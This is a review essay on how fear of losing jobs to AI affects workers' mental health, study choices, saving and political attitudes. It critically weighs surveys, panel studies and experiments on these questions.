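Workers who believe a forecast of mass job loss have to live with that belief for years before anyone knows whether the forecast was right. For decades before ChatGPT, psychologists studied job insecurity, the belief that one may lose one's present job, and found fairly consistently that it harms mental health. The evidence that fear of AI does the same is newer and much weaker.

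### Job insecurity before AI

A meta-analysis by Rönnblad and colleagues pooled earlier studies of job insecurity and later mental illness. It found that employees who felt insecure about their jobs had 1.52 times the odds of later mental ill health (confidence interval 1.35 to 1.70), according to *Fixed-term contract positions, unemployment and mental ill health*, a Danish study that reviews this research. If 10 percent of secure workers became ill, that odds ratio would mean that about 14 percent of insecure workers did, or roughly 40,000 extra cases for every million insecure workers.

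Depression can also make people pessimistic about their jobs, so it matters which comes first. The Swedish study *Reciprocal longitudinal associations between job insecurity and depressive symptoms* tested both directions in 965 women aged 35 or under, surveyed every two years between 2010 and 2020. Women who were one standard deviation more insecure about their jobs had depressive symptoms about 0.11 standard deviations higher two years later. The estimate for depressive symptoms predicting later insecurity was 0.06 and not statistically significant. These results support the view that insecurity comes first, but the second estimate is more than half the size of the first, so the study doesn't rule out that depression also increases insecurity.

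*Precarious Work as Risk Factor for 5-Year Increase in Depressive Symptoms* found an odds ratio of 2.47 for men who felt insecure in their jobs and 1.41 for women who did. The women's result could be due to chance, and the two confidence intervals overlap.

The results are less consistent when researchers look at people's contracts instead of their feelings. A Finnish study of 107,828 public employees found no more sick leave or early retirement for depression among those on fixed-term contracts than among permanent staff. A study of 600 workers in northern Sweden found that fixed-term workers had 1.79 times the odds of feeling depressed. The Danish review suggests that sick leave may be a poor measure of depression, which would explain the difference. Contract type is also a poor guide to what workers expect, since some temporary workers are confident of renewal and some permanent workers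 fear losing their jobs.

Researchers have called job insecurity and job loss "surprisingly identical twins" because worrying about losing a job can harm wellbeing about as much as losing it, according to Zillman (2026), in *Fewer than 1 in 4 workers feel their job is safe*. People who fear a layoff can therefore suffer much of its harm even if they keep their jobs. The comparison applies to wellbeing, not income, and unemployment is also associated with more physical illness and earlier death, according to the review *Identification and control of potential occupational safety and health hazards*.

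### Why the expectation hurts

Uncertainty is part of the explanation. People who might be dismissed don't know whether to look for a new job, retrain or wait, whereas those already dismissed can claim benefits and apply for other work. Workers also have little control over whether they are dismissed. AI may make the uncertainty last longer than a recession would, because someone who keeps their job this year could still lose it next year.

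Insecurity also changes how people see their employer. Hans De Witte, an emeritus professor of work psychology at KU Leuven in Belgium, told Zillman that employees withdraw when they feel the firm has taken back something it promised them. He rejects the idea that frightened staff work harder, citing "massive empirical evidence" for the opposite. Mindy Shoss, a psychologist at the University of Central Florida, has found that people who fear for their jobs prefer to play it safe and put effort into looking busy, for example by sending more messages or coming to work ill. Firms that announce AI layoffs partly to push the remaining staff to experiment with AI may therefore get less experimentation.

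A job also gives people status, company and a sense of being good at something. The psychiatric review *Artificial intelligence anxiety* describes the prospect of being replaced by AI as a threat to identity and self-worth as well as income. *Perception of AI-induced occupational replacement risk and withdrawal behavior* uses the same idea to explain why workers who feel replaceable disengage from their work.

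Professionals may have the most to lose in this respect. A lawyer whose firm is about to close can take the same skills to another firm, but a lawyer who expects software to do most legal work stands to lose the value of years of training and a title that friends and family recognise. *When AI threatens future careers* similarly distinguishes ordinary job insecurity, which concerns a person's current job, from the threat of AI, which extends to a whole field and can affect students who have never worked in it.

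Professionals are not necessarily the most distressed group, because they also tend to feel safer. In a survey of 39,000 workers in 36 countries that Zillman describes, 30 percent of those who use expertise to create something new felt confident that their job was safe. Only 18 percent of those who use expertise to solve similar problems each day felt this way, close to the 16 percent among people in repetitive jobs. Many accountants and paralegals probably belong in the 18 percent group. Professionals could plausibly suffer more than others from the same level of worry, but these surveys don't test that.

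### What AI anxiety scales measure

Psychologists have developed questionnaires to measure fear of AI, but a high score on one of them need not mean fear of losing a job. *Depression and Artificial Intelligence Anxiety Among Chinese University Students* describes four dimensions of AI anxiety:

- Learning anxiety is worry about understanding and mastering AI tools.
- Job replacement anxiety is worry that AI will take over people's jobs.
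- "Sociotechnical blindness" is worry about misuse of AI and consequences for society that nobody foresees.
- Configuration anxiety is unease about AI that looks or behaves like a human.

Suppose that each dimension is scored from 1 to 7 and the total is their average. A nurse who finds humanlike robots disturbing and struggles with new software scores 6, 1, 4 and 7, for an average of 4.5. A translator who is at ease with the technology but sure of being replaced scores 2, 7, 4 and 2, for an average of 3.75. The nurse appears more anxious about AI, although only the translator fears losing a job. Researchers studying work therefore need to report the job replacement score separately or ask people directly about that fear.

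### Workers who fear replacement

In *The Impact of AI-Induced Job Replacement Anxiety on Work Motivation, Turnover Intention* (2026), Yamada, Kursim and colleagues analysed the answers of 9,117 employed people in Japan who had used AI, from an online survey between December 2025 and February 2026. Respondents rated the statement "I am anxious that my job might be replaced by AI" on a seven-point scale. They also answered questions about their work and completed the K6, a standard six-question screen for psychological distress over the past 30 days.

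Workers who were more anxious about replacement were less engaged in their work, found it less meaningful and were more likely to want to quit. Middle-aged workers, however, tended to hold on to their jobs. Worse mental health was concentrated among younger and self-employed workers. Yamada and colleagues offer an economic explanation for the loss of motivation. Part of the reward for working hard is keeping the job, so workers who expect to lose it anyway have less reason to work hard.

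A one-time questionnaire cannot show whether fear of AI causes distress, because people who are anxious in general will probably also be anxious about AI. Yamada and colleagues tried to solve this problem with instrumental variables. They predicted each person's anxiety about AI from two scores for their occupation, the ILO's exposure index and a Japanese index of automation risk. A worker's temperament does not affect these scores, so the anxiety they predict should not simply reflect a nervous disposition.

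The method works only if an occupation's exposure affects distress through fear of replacement and in no other way, which is doubtful. Office clerks differ from builders in pay, workload and daily routine, and any of these could affect their mental health. AI may also have changed the work itself, since everyone in the sample had used it. People also choose their occupations, so temperament may influence exposure after all. The Japanese study is more careful than a simple correlation, but it doesn't settle whether fear of replacement causes distress.

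Studies of older technology have found similar patterns. Yamada and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Abeliansky and others, which found that greater exposure to industrial robots worsened workers' mental health, mainly by making them worry about job security. In France, Blasco and others found more severe mental disorders among workers in automatable occupations, and pointed to the fear of having to change jobs. These results make it more plausible that fear of AI harms people, although the workers most exposed to robots are mostly not those most exposed to language models.

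*AI and Worker Well-Being* (2026), by Bryson, Kauhanen and Rouvinen, uses nationally representative surveys of employees in Finland from 2018 (4,110 respondents) and 2023 (5,742 respondents). The fear of being replaced by technology was no more common in 2023 than in 2018, and it did not predict whether people later changed occupation or left work. But 71 percent of respondents in 2023 said their workplace did not use AI at all, so most had little to react to. The 2018 survey was face to face and the 2023 one was online, which could hide a change in fear, because people may admit to different worries in front of an interviewer.

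### Workers who use AI

More studies have examined AI use than fear of AI, and the studies of use have mostly found mild or positive results. Bather, Cuevas and colleagues (2026) analysed a US government survey of 6,238 employed adults from March 2026 in *Associations of artificial intelligence use at work with psychological distress*. About 7.7 percent of those who used AI at work had moderate to severe distress, compared with 7.3 percent of those who did not, a difference that could easily be due to chance. People who used AI for more kinds of task were slightly more satisfied with their lives but also more likely to feel lonely, perhaps because they asked colleagues for help less often. The survey had no question about fear of losing one's job.

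In Finland, AI use seems to go along with stress, but not because of fear of losing one's job. Dang and Huynh (2026), in *AI and Stress*, matched AI users with non-users who were similar in other respects. AI users were 4.4 percentage points, or about a quarter, more likely to report stress, which implies an increase from roughly 17 to 22 percent. They also did more unpaid work and were more intensely absorbed in their jobs, but they did not feel less secure. Matching accounts only for differences the survey recorded, so part of the gap may exist because firms that already put staff under pressure adopted AI sooner. Even so, higher distress among AI users is not enough to show that they fear being replaced.

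An OECD survey in seven countries, conducted in early 2022 at manufacturing and finance firms that had adopted AI, shows how much people's general mood affects such answers. Nakavachara (2025), in *AI and Worker Well-Being*, found that AI users were 12.8 percentage points more likely than non-users to say that AI had improved mental health at work. But whether or not they used AI, people who were satisfied with their jobs were about 19 points more likely to say so than people who weren't. If satisfied workers credit AI for their good mood, dissatisfied ones may well blame it for their bad mood. Users and non-users also answered different questions, since users rated AI's effect on themselves and non-users rated its effect on workers in their company.

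### Panels of exposed and less exposed workers

Panel studies follow the same people for years, so a person's lasting tendency to worry appears both before and after AI arrives and cancels out when the two periods are compared. Nakavachara cites the best-known example, a 2025 study of German workers by Giuntella, König and Stella. They found no significant decline in the mental health of workers exposed to AI, and some improvement in how these workers rated their health and how satisfied they were with it. One possible reason is that AI reduced physical strain.

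Duran-Vanegas and Tuda (2025), in *The Impact of AI Exposure on Labour Market Outcomes and Well-Being*, applied a similar design to an Australian household survey that began in 2001. They counted an occupation as exposed if it scored above the median on an index based on AI benchmarks, and compared how workers' answers changed after 2016 in exposed occupations and others. Exposed workers became less satisfied with their job security by 0.03 standard deviations. This is a very small change, about 0.05 points on a ten-point scale if answers about job security vary as much as answers about job satisfaction overall. Exposed workers also reported more freedom in how they did their work, and their mental health did not change significantly.

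In an alternative test of the Australian result, Duran-Vanegas and Tuda included only people who had joined the workforce before 2010 and classed them by the occupation they had then. Exposed workers' mental health scores did fall relative to other workers' in this test. This could matter because the test still counts people as exposed if they left an exposed occupation in distress, while the main analysis does not. However, the study tested more than 20 outcomes in several versions, so chance alone would probably produce a few significant results.

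Average differences in health between occupations could be small even if fear of losing a job harms the people who feel it. Suppose that 30 percent of exposed workers and 20 percent of others feel insecure, and that 14 percent of insecure workers become ill, compared with 10 percent of secure ones. Then 11.2 percent of exposed workers become ill, compared with 10.8 percent of the others. A difference of 0.4 points is hard to detect in a household survey. Exposure is a poor measure of fear, as is having a fixed-term contract. Asking the same people every year whether they fear replacement would be a much better test.

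Timing also limits both panels. The German data end in 2020 and the Australian data in 2022, when few of these workers had seen a program write a report or a page of code. The panels therefore mostly show the effects of earlier AI, such as image recognition and prediction software.

### The proposed "AI replacement dysfunction"

McNamara and Thornton (2025), two psychiatrists at the University of Florida, propose a name for severe distress about losing one's work to AI in *Artificial Intelligence Replacement Dysfunction (AIRD)*. They describe a persistent fear of job loss or obsolescence that interferes with daily life. Symptoms could include anxiety, insomnia, hopelessness and a loss of professional identity, in people with no other psychiatric disorder that explains them. AIRD is not a recognised diagnosis, and McNamara and Thornton note that it does not appear in the DSM, the American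 manual of mental disorders. Their paper offers a framework and predicts how the condition will appear in patients, but reports no patient data.

Other writers already treat the proposal as more established than it is. In their study of job loss fears, Hartley and colleagues write that psychiatrists have "identified a syndrome" and that workers' concerns have been recognised clinically.

McNamara and Thornton also suggest a screening questionnaire with five statements, each scored from 0 to 4. The statements cover worry about replacement, the feeling that one's skills are becoming obsolete, avoiding news about AI, trouble imagining a meaningful future in one's career, and distress about AI at work. A total of 10 or more may call for further attention. Nobody has validated the questionnaire, and McNamara and Thornton say the cut-off needs further research.

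The threshold looks low for identifying a disorder. A translator can score 10 without reporting any distress or avoiding the news, by being sure that AI will replace the profession (4) and that translation skills are losing value (4), and finding it somewhat hard to picture the rest of a career (2). That person may have a bleak but reasonable view of the market.

A name could still be useful if it prompts doctors to ask patients with insomnia about their work. But McNamara and Thornton mostly recommend existing treatments, such as cognitive behavioural therapy for insomnia, which doctors can offer without a new diagnosis. They also warn doctors to check for depression, adjustment disorder and other causes before blaming AI. Researchers would need to show that the proposed condition differs from these before it could count as separate.

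### What may soften the effect

People who feel able to learn new tools seem to cope better. Nakavachara cites a 2024 study by Kim and Lee in which stress and burnout rose when AI arrived at work, particularly among workers who doubted their ability to adapt. This suggests that training could help by building confidence, but offering a course may not be enough. *Equal Provision, Unequal Benefit*, a study of more than 8,000 employees in 27 European countries, found that the benefit of employers' digital training depended on workers' social class. It also found only a weak negative link between exposure to AI at work and wellbeing, and no reliable evidence that a sense of threat explained it.

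Managers may matter as much as training. In *The Sum of All (Workplace) Fears*, Makridis uses Gallup's panel of American workers from 2023 to 2026 to argue that people's reactions to AI depend on how managers oversee its introduction as well as on exposure. A study cited by Bryson and colleagues found that job satisfaction among staff in Poland's financial sector depended more on leadership and organisational support than on enthusiasm for AI.

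Employers can also reduce uncertainty without knowing how many jobs AI will affect. Shoss told Zillman that workers want to know how the firm will make decisions, whether staff will have a say and how it will carry out changes. A law firm could tell its paralegals which tasks it will test AI on, invite them to judge the results, and promise six months' notice before cutting positions. Giving staff a say should help because lack of control is part of what makes insecurity harmful. This advice is based more on general research into job insecurity than on trials of AI.

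Public policy may also protect people. Bryson and colleagues suggest that Finns' fears stayed stable partly because Finland has a strong safety net and high trust. A worker who would keep much of their income after a dismissal has less to fear. But a study of one country cannot test this, and slow adoption of AI is at least as good an explanation.

Most of this evidence comes from comparing workers who have supportive employers with workers who don't. Supportive employers may also be more profitable and less likely to cut jobs, so their staff may be calmer because their jobs really are safer. In a better test, a large firm would introduce AI in the same way everywhere but randomly assign some offices to receive training, early information or a vote on how to use it. Researchers would then track the mental health of staff in all the offices.

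## Studies of behaviour: careers, spending and politics

People who expect AI to take their jobs can act on that belief years before their jobs are affected. A student who gives up programming or a family that puts off buying a car makes a sacrifice even if the job losses never come. The clearest recent change is in what American students choose to study, although fear of AI may explain only part of it.

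### Students leaving computer science

Undergraduate enrolment in computer and information science fell by more than 12 percent in autumn 2026, while enrolment in health subjects grew, according to the National Student Clearinghouse Research Center's *Preliminary Fall Enrollment Trends* (2026). It compares institutions that report their numbers every year. The figures are preliminary, and final ones will follow in January.

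| Change from autumn 2025 | Computer and information science | Health | All subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four-year colleges | −12.4% | +6.2% | 0.0% (private) to +0.3% (public) |
| Two-year colleges | −12.3% | +4.3% | +1.2% (community colleges) |
| Graduate programmes | −10.4% | +2.0% | −1.6% |

Young people have not turned away from college. Barshay (2026), in *Americans may have soured on college*, points out that Americans' opinion of college has changed far more than their behaviour, and total enrolment rose from 2022 to 2024. Students who would have taken computer science seem mostly to be choosing other subjects.

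Students may be avoiding computing because they expect AI to write most code by the time they graduate, or because programmers who graduated last year are struggling to find work. Entry-level hiring in exposed occupations has slowed, and students can know this without having any view about AI. If fear of AI were the main cause, one would expect similar falls in other subjects that lead to exposed jobs, such as accounting and translation. The Clearinghouse mentions no such falls in its summary, which suggests that the technology industry's hiring slump matters a good deal. But programming is also the work that AI has most visibly learned to do, so students could reasonably fear for programmers more than for accountants. The growth in health subjects fits both explanations, since nursing is less exposed to AI and easier to find a job in.

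Other causes clearly matter for graduate programmes. The EDU Ledger's *Fall College Enrollment Holds Steady as Master’s Programs Slide, Clearinghouse Finds* (2026) lists high costs and new limits on federal graduate loans alongside uncertainty about AI. Master's enrolment in all subjects fell by 3.7 percent, about a third of the percentage fall in graduate computing. The decline also began before this autumn. Quinn (2026), in *New, Full-Time Enrollees in Science, Health Grad Programs Dropped 10% Last Year*, reports that first-time, full-time enrolment in graduate science, engineering and health programmes fell by about 10 percent from 2024 to 2025.

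Leaving computing may be a mistake, since graduates who took more AI-exposed courses found work slightly faster in Frank and colleagues' study. But those graduates came from earlier classes, and the finding may not hold for students who started college in 2026, who will look for work in about 2030.

### Retraining and changing occupation

In a survey of 18,000 workers in 16 countries, 30 percent feared losing their job to technology, and those who felt most at risk said they were the most willing to retrain, according to the University of Oxford's *Employees who fear technology-induced unemployment more likely to retrain*. Women, young workers and people on lower incomes worried most.

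The survey can't show that fear makes people want to retrain, because ambitious workers may both follow the news about automation and like taking courses. To separate these explanations, the economists Golin and Rauh, of the universities of Zurich and Cambridge, gave information about automation risk to a random part of a sample of about 4,300 American workers. The information did not change their intentions to retrain or switch occupation, but it made them more likely to say they would join a union to protect their jobs. Most of the change came from workers who learned that the risk was higher than they had thought.

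Joining a union may seem a better choice than taking a course to someone who doesn't know which skills will still be valuable in ten years. Saying in a poll that you might join a union is also easier than taking a course, which requires time and money.

Aoki, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Expecting job replacement by GenAI*, tested whether alarming forecasts make people want to learn AI. In May and June 2024 they surveyed 4,144 full-time employees in the United States and Japan, mostly in office and creative jobs. They told one random group that AI could replace 14 percent of current jobs and another that it could replace 47 percent. Both groups changed their own estimates in response. Japanese workers who came to expect more replacement became more willing to use AI at work. Americans did not become more willing to use or learn it, but they did come to expect weaker demand for their work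 in the short term, particularly those with more education.

The two numbers, including Frey and Osborne's 47 percent, came from studies of how much work is exposed to automation. The researchers changed "exposed" to "replaced" because they thought respondents would find "exposed" ambiguous. The experiment therefore tests how people react to the popular misreading of these studies, which is probably the version most workers have heard.

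Enrolment data show little sign of a rush into manual trades. Enrolment at community colleges, which teach many of these trades, grew by 1.2 percent in autumn 2026, but the colleges also teach academic subjects and health care. Stated intentions are also a weak guide to what people will do. An experiment registered as *AI Beliefs and Policy Preferences*, which ran in June 2026, should be more informative because it records whether participants opt in to upskilling, not only whether they say they would like to.

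### How economists detect spending cuts before a layoff

If people expect to lose their income, they should spend less now and save the difference. This is hard to test because people who are about to lose their jobs may already be earning less, and would cut spending for that reason alone.

Hendren (2017), in *Knowledge of Future Job Loss and Implications for Unemployment Insurance*, found a way around the problem. A long-running American household survey, the Panel Study of Income Dynamics, records families' spending on food. Hendren took household heads who had a job in each of two consecutive years and compared those who were unemployed in the third year with those who were not:

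growth in food spending from year 1 to year 2 = constant + d × (unemployed in year 3) + effects of age and calendar year + error

Here d is the extra change in spending among people who were still employed but about to become unemployed. It was −2.7 percent, with a standard error of 1.0. Their income had not fallen before they lost their jobs, and the estimate hardly changed when Hendren adjusted for changes in income. The most natural explanation is that these families expected the job loss. Their food spending fell by a further 7 to 8 percent when they became unemployed.

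In another survey, workers over 50 gave the percent chance that they would lose their job in the next 12 months. Spouses of workers who put the chance above 50 percent were about 2 percentage points more likely to have started working than spouses of those who put it at zero. That is a large difference, since only about 4 percent of spouses started work between one survey and the next. The link was equally strong among workers who kept their jobs over the following year, so the fear was enough to change what the family did. Workers' answers from two years earlier did not predict whether their spouses started working, which makes it less likely that the link arises because insecure workers tend to marry people who move in and out of jobs.

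Hendren estimates that workers who would soon lose their jobs cut food spending by 2.7 percent in the year when their perceived risk of job loss rose by about 10 percentage points relative to other workers. The workers Hartley and colleagues surveyed saw a 20 percent chance of losing their job to AI within two years. If their perceived risk had risen by 20 points, their food spending would fall by very roughly 5 percent. But people overstate their risk in surveys. Hendren's older workers reported an average risk of 15.7 percent when only 3.1 percent lost their jobs, and each extra point of reported risk went with just 0.08 points of extra actual risk. If families respond to the actual risk and not the risk they report, the cut would be about half a percent.

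### Mixed evidence on spending

Hartley and colleagues cite Melvin Stephens as well as Hendren for the claim that workers change their spending when they expect a layoff, but Stephens' results do not clearly support this. In *Job Loss Expectations, Realizations, and Household Consumption Behavior* (2003), he found that workers' expectations predicted who would lose a job, and that losing one significantly reduced household spending. If families who expected the loss had already cut back, their spending should have fallen less when the job ended, but Stephens found little evidence that it did.

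Both studies can be right if most people learn about a layoff late. Hendren estimates that about 80 percent of the information about a job loss arrives in the year before it happens. A family with a few months' warning can cut back a little but cannot save enough to avoid a sharp drop in spending later.

Pettinicchi and Vellekoop (2019), in *Job Loss Expectations, Durable Consumption and Household Finances*, linked nearly 20,000 answers from Dutch workers about their risk of job loss to official data on employment, car registrations and wealth. Workers who thought they were more likely to lose their job bought cheaper cars and fewer new ones, saved more and held fewer risky assets. People can postpone buying a car more easily than buying food, so it makes sense that worry would affect car purchases. Some of the difference could arise because workers on temporary contracts may find it harder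 to borrow. In Britain, the Bank of England paper *Does job insecurity affect household consumption?* (2004) also found that job insecurity reduces spending.

None of these studies concerns AI, and people may respond differently to it. Most of the workers studied feared losing a particular job within about a year. Someone who thinks AI will end their profession within the next decade has more time to save, but much more income to replace.

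### Saving among workers who fear AI

The first direct test found the opposite of what the theory predicts. The Boston Fed's *How Concerns about Artificial Intelligence and Affordability Have Affected Workers’ Expectations* (2026) used a national survey of about 1,300 household heads that included questions on AI in December 2024 and December 2025. After adjusting for income, age and other characteristics, workers who worried about losing their job to AI were about 8 percentage points more likely than others to expect to save a smaller share of their earnings in the coming year.

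Money troubles probably explain part of this. In 2025, 41 percent of workers could no longer afford what they had bought the year before, and 35 percent of that group expected to save less, compared with 11 percent of the rest. The effect was nearly twice as large among people who had both problems as among those who only had trouble affording things. Workers who are already short of money can't save more, however frightened they are. Higher-income workers were less likely to expect to save less.

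The question also asked about a change from one year to the next. A worker who began saving hard in 2025 because of AI and expects to live partly on those savings in 2026 would agree that their saving rate will fall, as would someone who expects to be laid off soon. About 10 percent of the 2025 respondents, at most 130 people, feared for their own jobs, so the results for older and younger worried workers rest on very small groups. The study gives good reason to doubt that fear of AI has caused a large rise in saving, but it measures expectations rather than actual saving.

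Fear may also make people look for another job sooner. Hartley and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Lehner and others in which workers changed their job search in response to the risk of a layoff. If many workers looked early, some would leave exposed occupations before any cuts, and employers could reduce their staff without dismissing anyone.

### Experiments on political attitudes

Economists and political scientists have studied whether the prospect of losing a job to machines makes people want more state help or limits on the technology. A simple poll is not enough to show this, because left-leaning voters may both worry more about AI and favour higher benefits for other reasons. Researchers therefore give information to randomly chosen people and compare their answers with everyone else's.

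In March 2024, Anil Menon of the University of California, Merced, and Baobao Zhang surveyed 2,440 American adults. Three groups read that experts predicted a breakthrough in 2026, 2030 or 2060, after which machines could replace workers such as software engineers, legal clerks, teachers and nurses. A fourth group read nothing about timing. According to UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI*, people told the change was imminent were not significantly more alarmed than those given a distant date. Reading the forecasts made people slightly more worried but did not noticeably change their support for retraining programmes or a basic income. Menon concludes that Americans' beliefs about automation are "stubborn".

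With about 610 people in each group, support for a policy would have to differ by nearly 6 points between two groups to be distinguishable from chance. The experiment therefore rules out a large change in support, but could have missed a modest one.

Reassuring information can reduce people's fears. Arntz, Blesse and Doerrenberg (2024), in *The End of Work Feels Near*, surveyed people in the United States and Germany. A majority saw digital technology as a major threat to employment overall, while a quarter were concerned about their own prospects. Reading research findings on automation's likely effects reduced these concerns, though the response depended on people's prior beliefs.

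*Attitudes toward automation and the demand for policies addressing job loss*, by Magistro, Loewen and colleagues, reports an experiment in Australia, Canada, Britain and the United States. Participants were told about the costs and benefits of a firm's decision to automate, including the effect on prices. This information changed how fair they thought the decision was, but their views on what the government should do were much harder to change.

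The effects on policy are probably so small for several reasons. Most Americans already expected AI to reduce the number of jobs, so they learned little from a forecast of job loss. Views on benefits and taxes also tend to follow party loyalty, which a paragraph in a survey won't change. And most people think their own job is fairly safe, so they may see retraining as something for other people.

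Averages can also hide changes in opposite directions. Suppose half the participants think their risk is 10 percent and half think it is 30 percent, and all of them read that it is 20. If everyone moves halfway towards that figure, the first half goes up to 15 and the second goes down to 25, so the average stays at 20. Support for a basic income could rise in one half and fall in the other with no overall change. Golin and Rauh's results fit this, since the workers who reacted were mostly those whose estimates had been too low.

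Participants in survey experiments read a few sentences and answer questions minutes later, whereas a worker who watches colleagues lose their jobs to software may think about it for years. Small effects in these experiments are therefore poor evidence of how voters would react to mass layoffs.

### Voters and the parties

Before the November 2026 midterm elections, a polling centre run by the Associated Press and NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, interviewed 2,140 adults. The results are in AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026):

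| Answer | Share of adults |
|---|---|
| AI is developing too quickly | 64% |
| – Democrats | 76% |
| – Republicans | 54% |
| Trust the Democratic Party more on AI | 23% |
| Trust the Republican Party more on AI | 21% |
| Trust neither party to do a good job | 39% |

The two-point difference in trust between the parties is smaller than the poll's margin of error of 2.9 points. About eight in ten adults said that protecting American workers should be extremely or very important in the government's approach to AI, with similar shares in both parties. Fewer than half said this about competing with China, according to Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026). Neither party has won over the voters who worry about AI and jobs, so both have a reason to seek their support.

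The eight-in-ten figure overstates how much people agree. Few people would tell a pollster that protecting workers doesn't matter, and the question did not mention drawbacks such as higher taxes, higher prices or slower growth. Voters who agree on the aim may disagree about a particular tax or ban. The poll also doesn't show why people think AI is moving too fast. Ron Theusch, a truck driver in Minnesota, told the Associated Press that his main concern was job losses, including his own, but he also mentioned the film *Terminator*.

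Job fears are central to the case for taxing AI, since supporters want to use the revenue to help displaced workers. In the interview in which he predicted mass job losses, Amodei floated a "token tax" that would take perhaps 3 percent of what AI companies earn when people use their models. A tax that small would raise money without saving many jobs. If an AI agent can do a freelance project well for $150 and a person charges $633, the average price in the Remote Labor Index, even a tax that doubled the agent's price would leave it at less than half the person's. A tax would affect hiring mostly where AI and people cost about the same.

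Calls to slow AI down are based more on safety than on jobs. Fortune reports that the leaders of some AI companies want a slowdown so that regulation can catch up, and that Donald Trump has resisted because of competition with China. A slowdown could still protect workers by giving them time. If 3 percent of an occupation retires each year and nobody replaces them, it can shrink by a fifth in about seven years without layoffs. If AI lets employers make the same cut within two years, most of it would have to come from dismissals. A ban on more advanced AI would do less for workers whose tasks today's systems can already do, because firms could keep using those systems.

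### Whether fear could cause shortages

A profession that students avoid out of fear may later run short of people. Students respond to the current job market, which may have changed by the time they graduate about four years later. Economists call the resulting pattern a cobweb cycle. A shortage of graduates raises pay, which attracts too many students, and pay falls again when they enter the job market.

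Enrolment in computing has fallen, and firms have hired fewer young people in occupations exposed to AI. Fear of AI probably caused part of the fall in enrolment, but this is unproven. A later shortage of workers is still conjecture.

A shortage of programmers caused by falling enrolment would take years to develop. In a country with 100,000 programmers and 4,000 graduates joining them each year, a lasting 12 percent fall in intake would mean 480 fewer graduates a year, or about 1,900 after four years, which is 2 percent of the profession. If enrolment kept falling by 12 percent a year, the fourth class would be 40 percent smaller than the original one, and about 4,300 programmers, or 4 percent of the profession, would be missing by then. Whether employers would notice depends on how AI affects employment in the meantime. In Anthropic's "substantial" scenario, employment in cognitive occupations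 falls by 3.9 percent by 2030, which would roughly match the larger shortfall. In its "modest" scenario, employment falls by only 0.5 percent, and firms would be competing for too few graduates.

Hospitals would be in serious trouble now if medical students had taken Hinton's advice and avoided radiology.

Employers could make a shortage worse by cutting junior posts in anticipation of AI, since today's juniors would check AI's work in ten years. There is some evidence that employers do not respond this way. In *Beliefs about Bots* (2025), researchers gave a random group of German tax-advice firms information on how much of their work machines could do. The firms had underestimated this and raised their estimates. They planned more training but did not change their hiring plans for the near future. German tax advisers may be unusually cautious employers, and it is easier for firms to keep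 their plans steady than their actual staffing. The American firms in Hosseini and Lichtinger's study did cut junior hiring.
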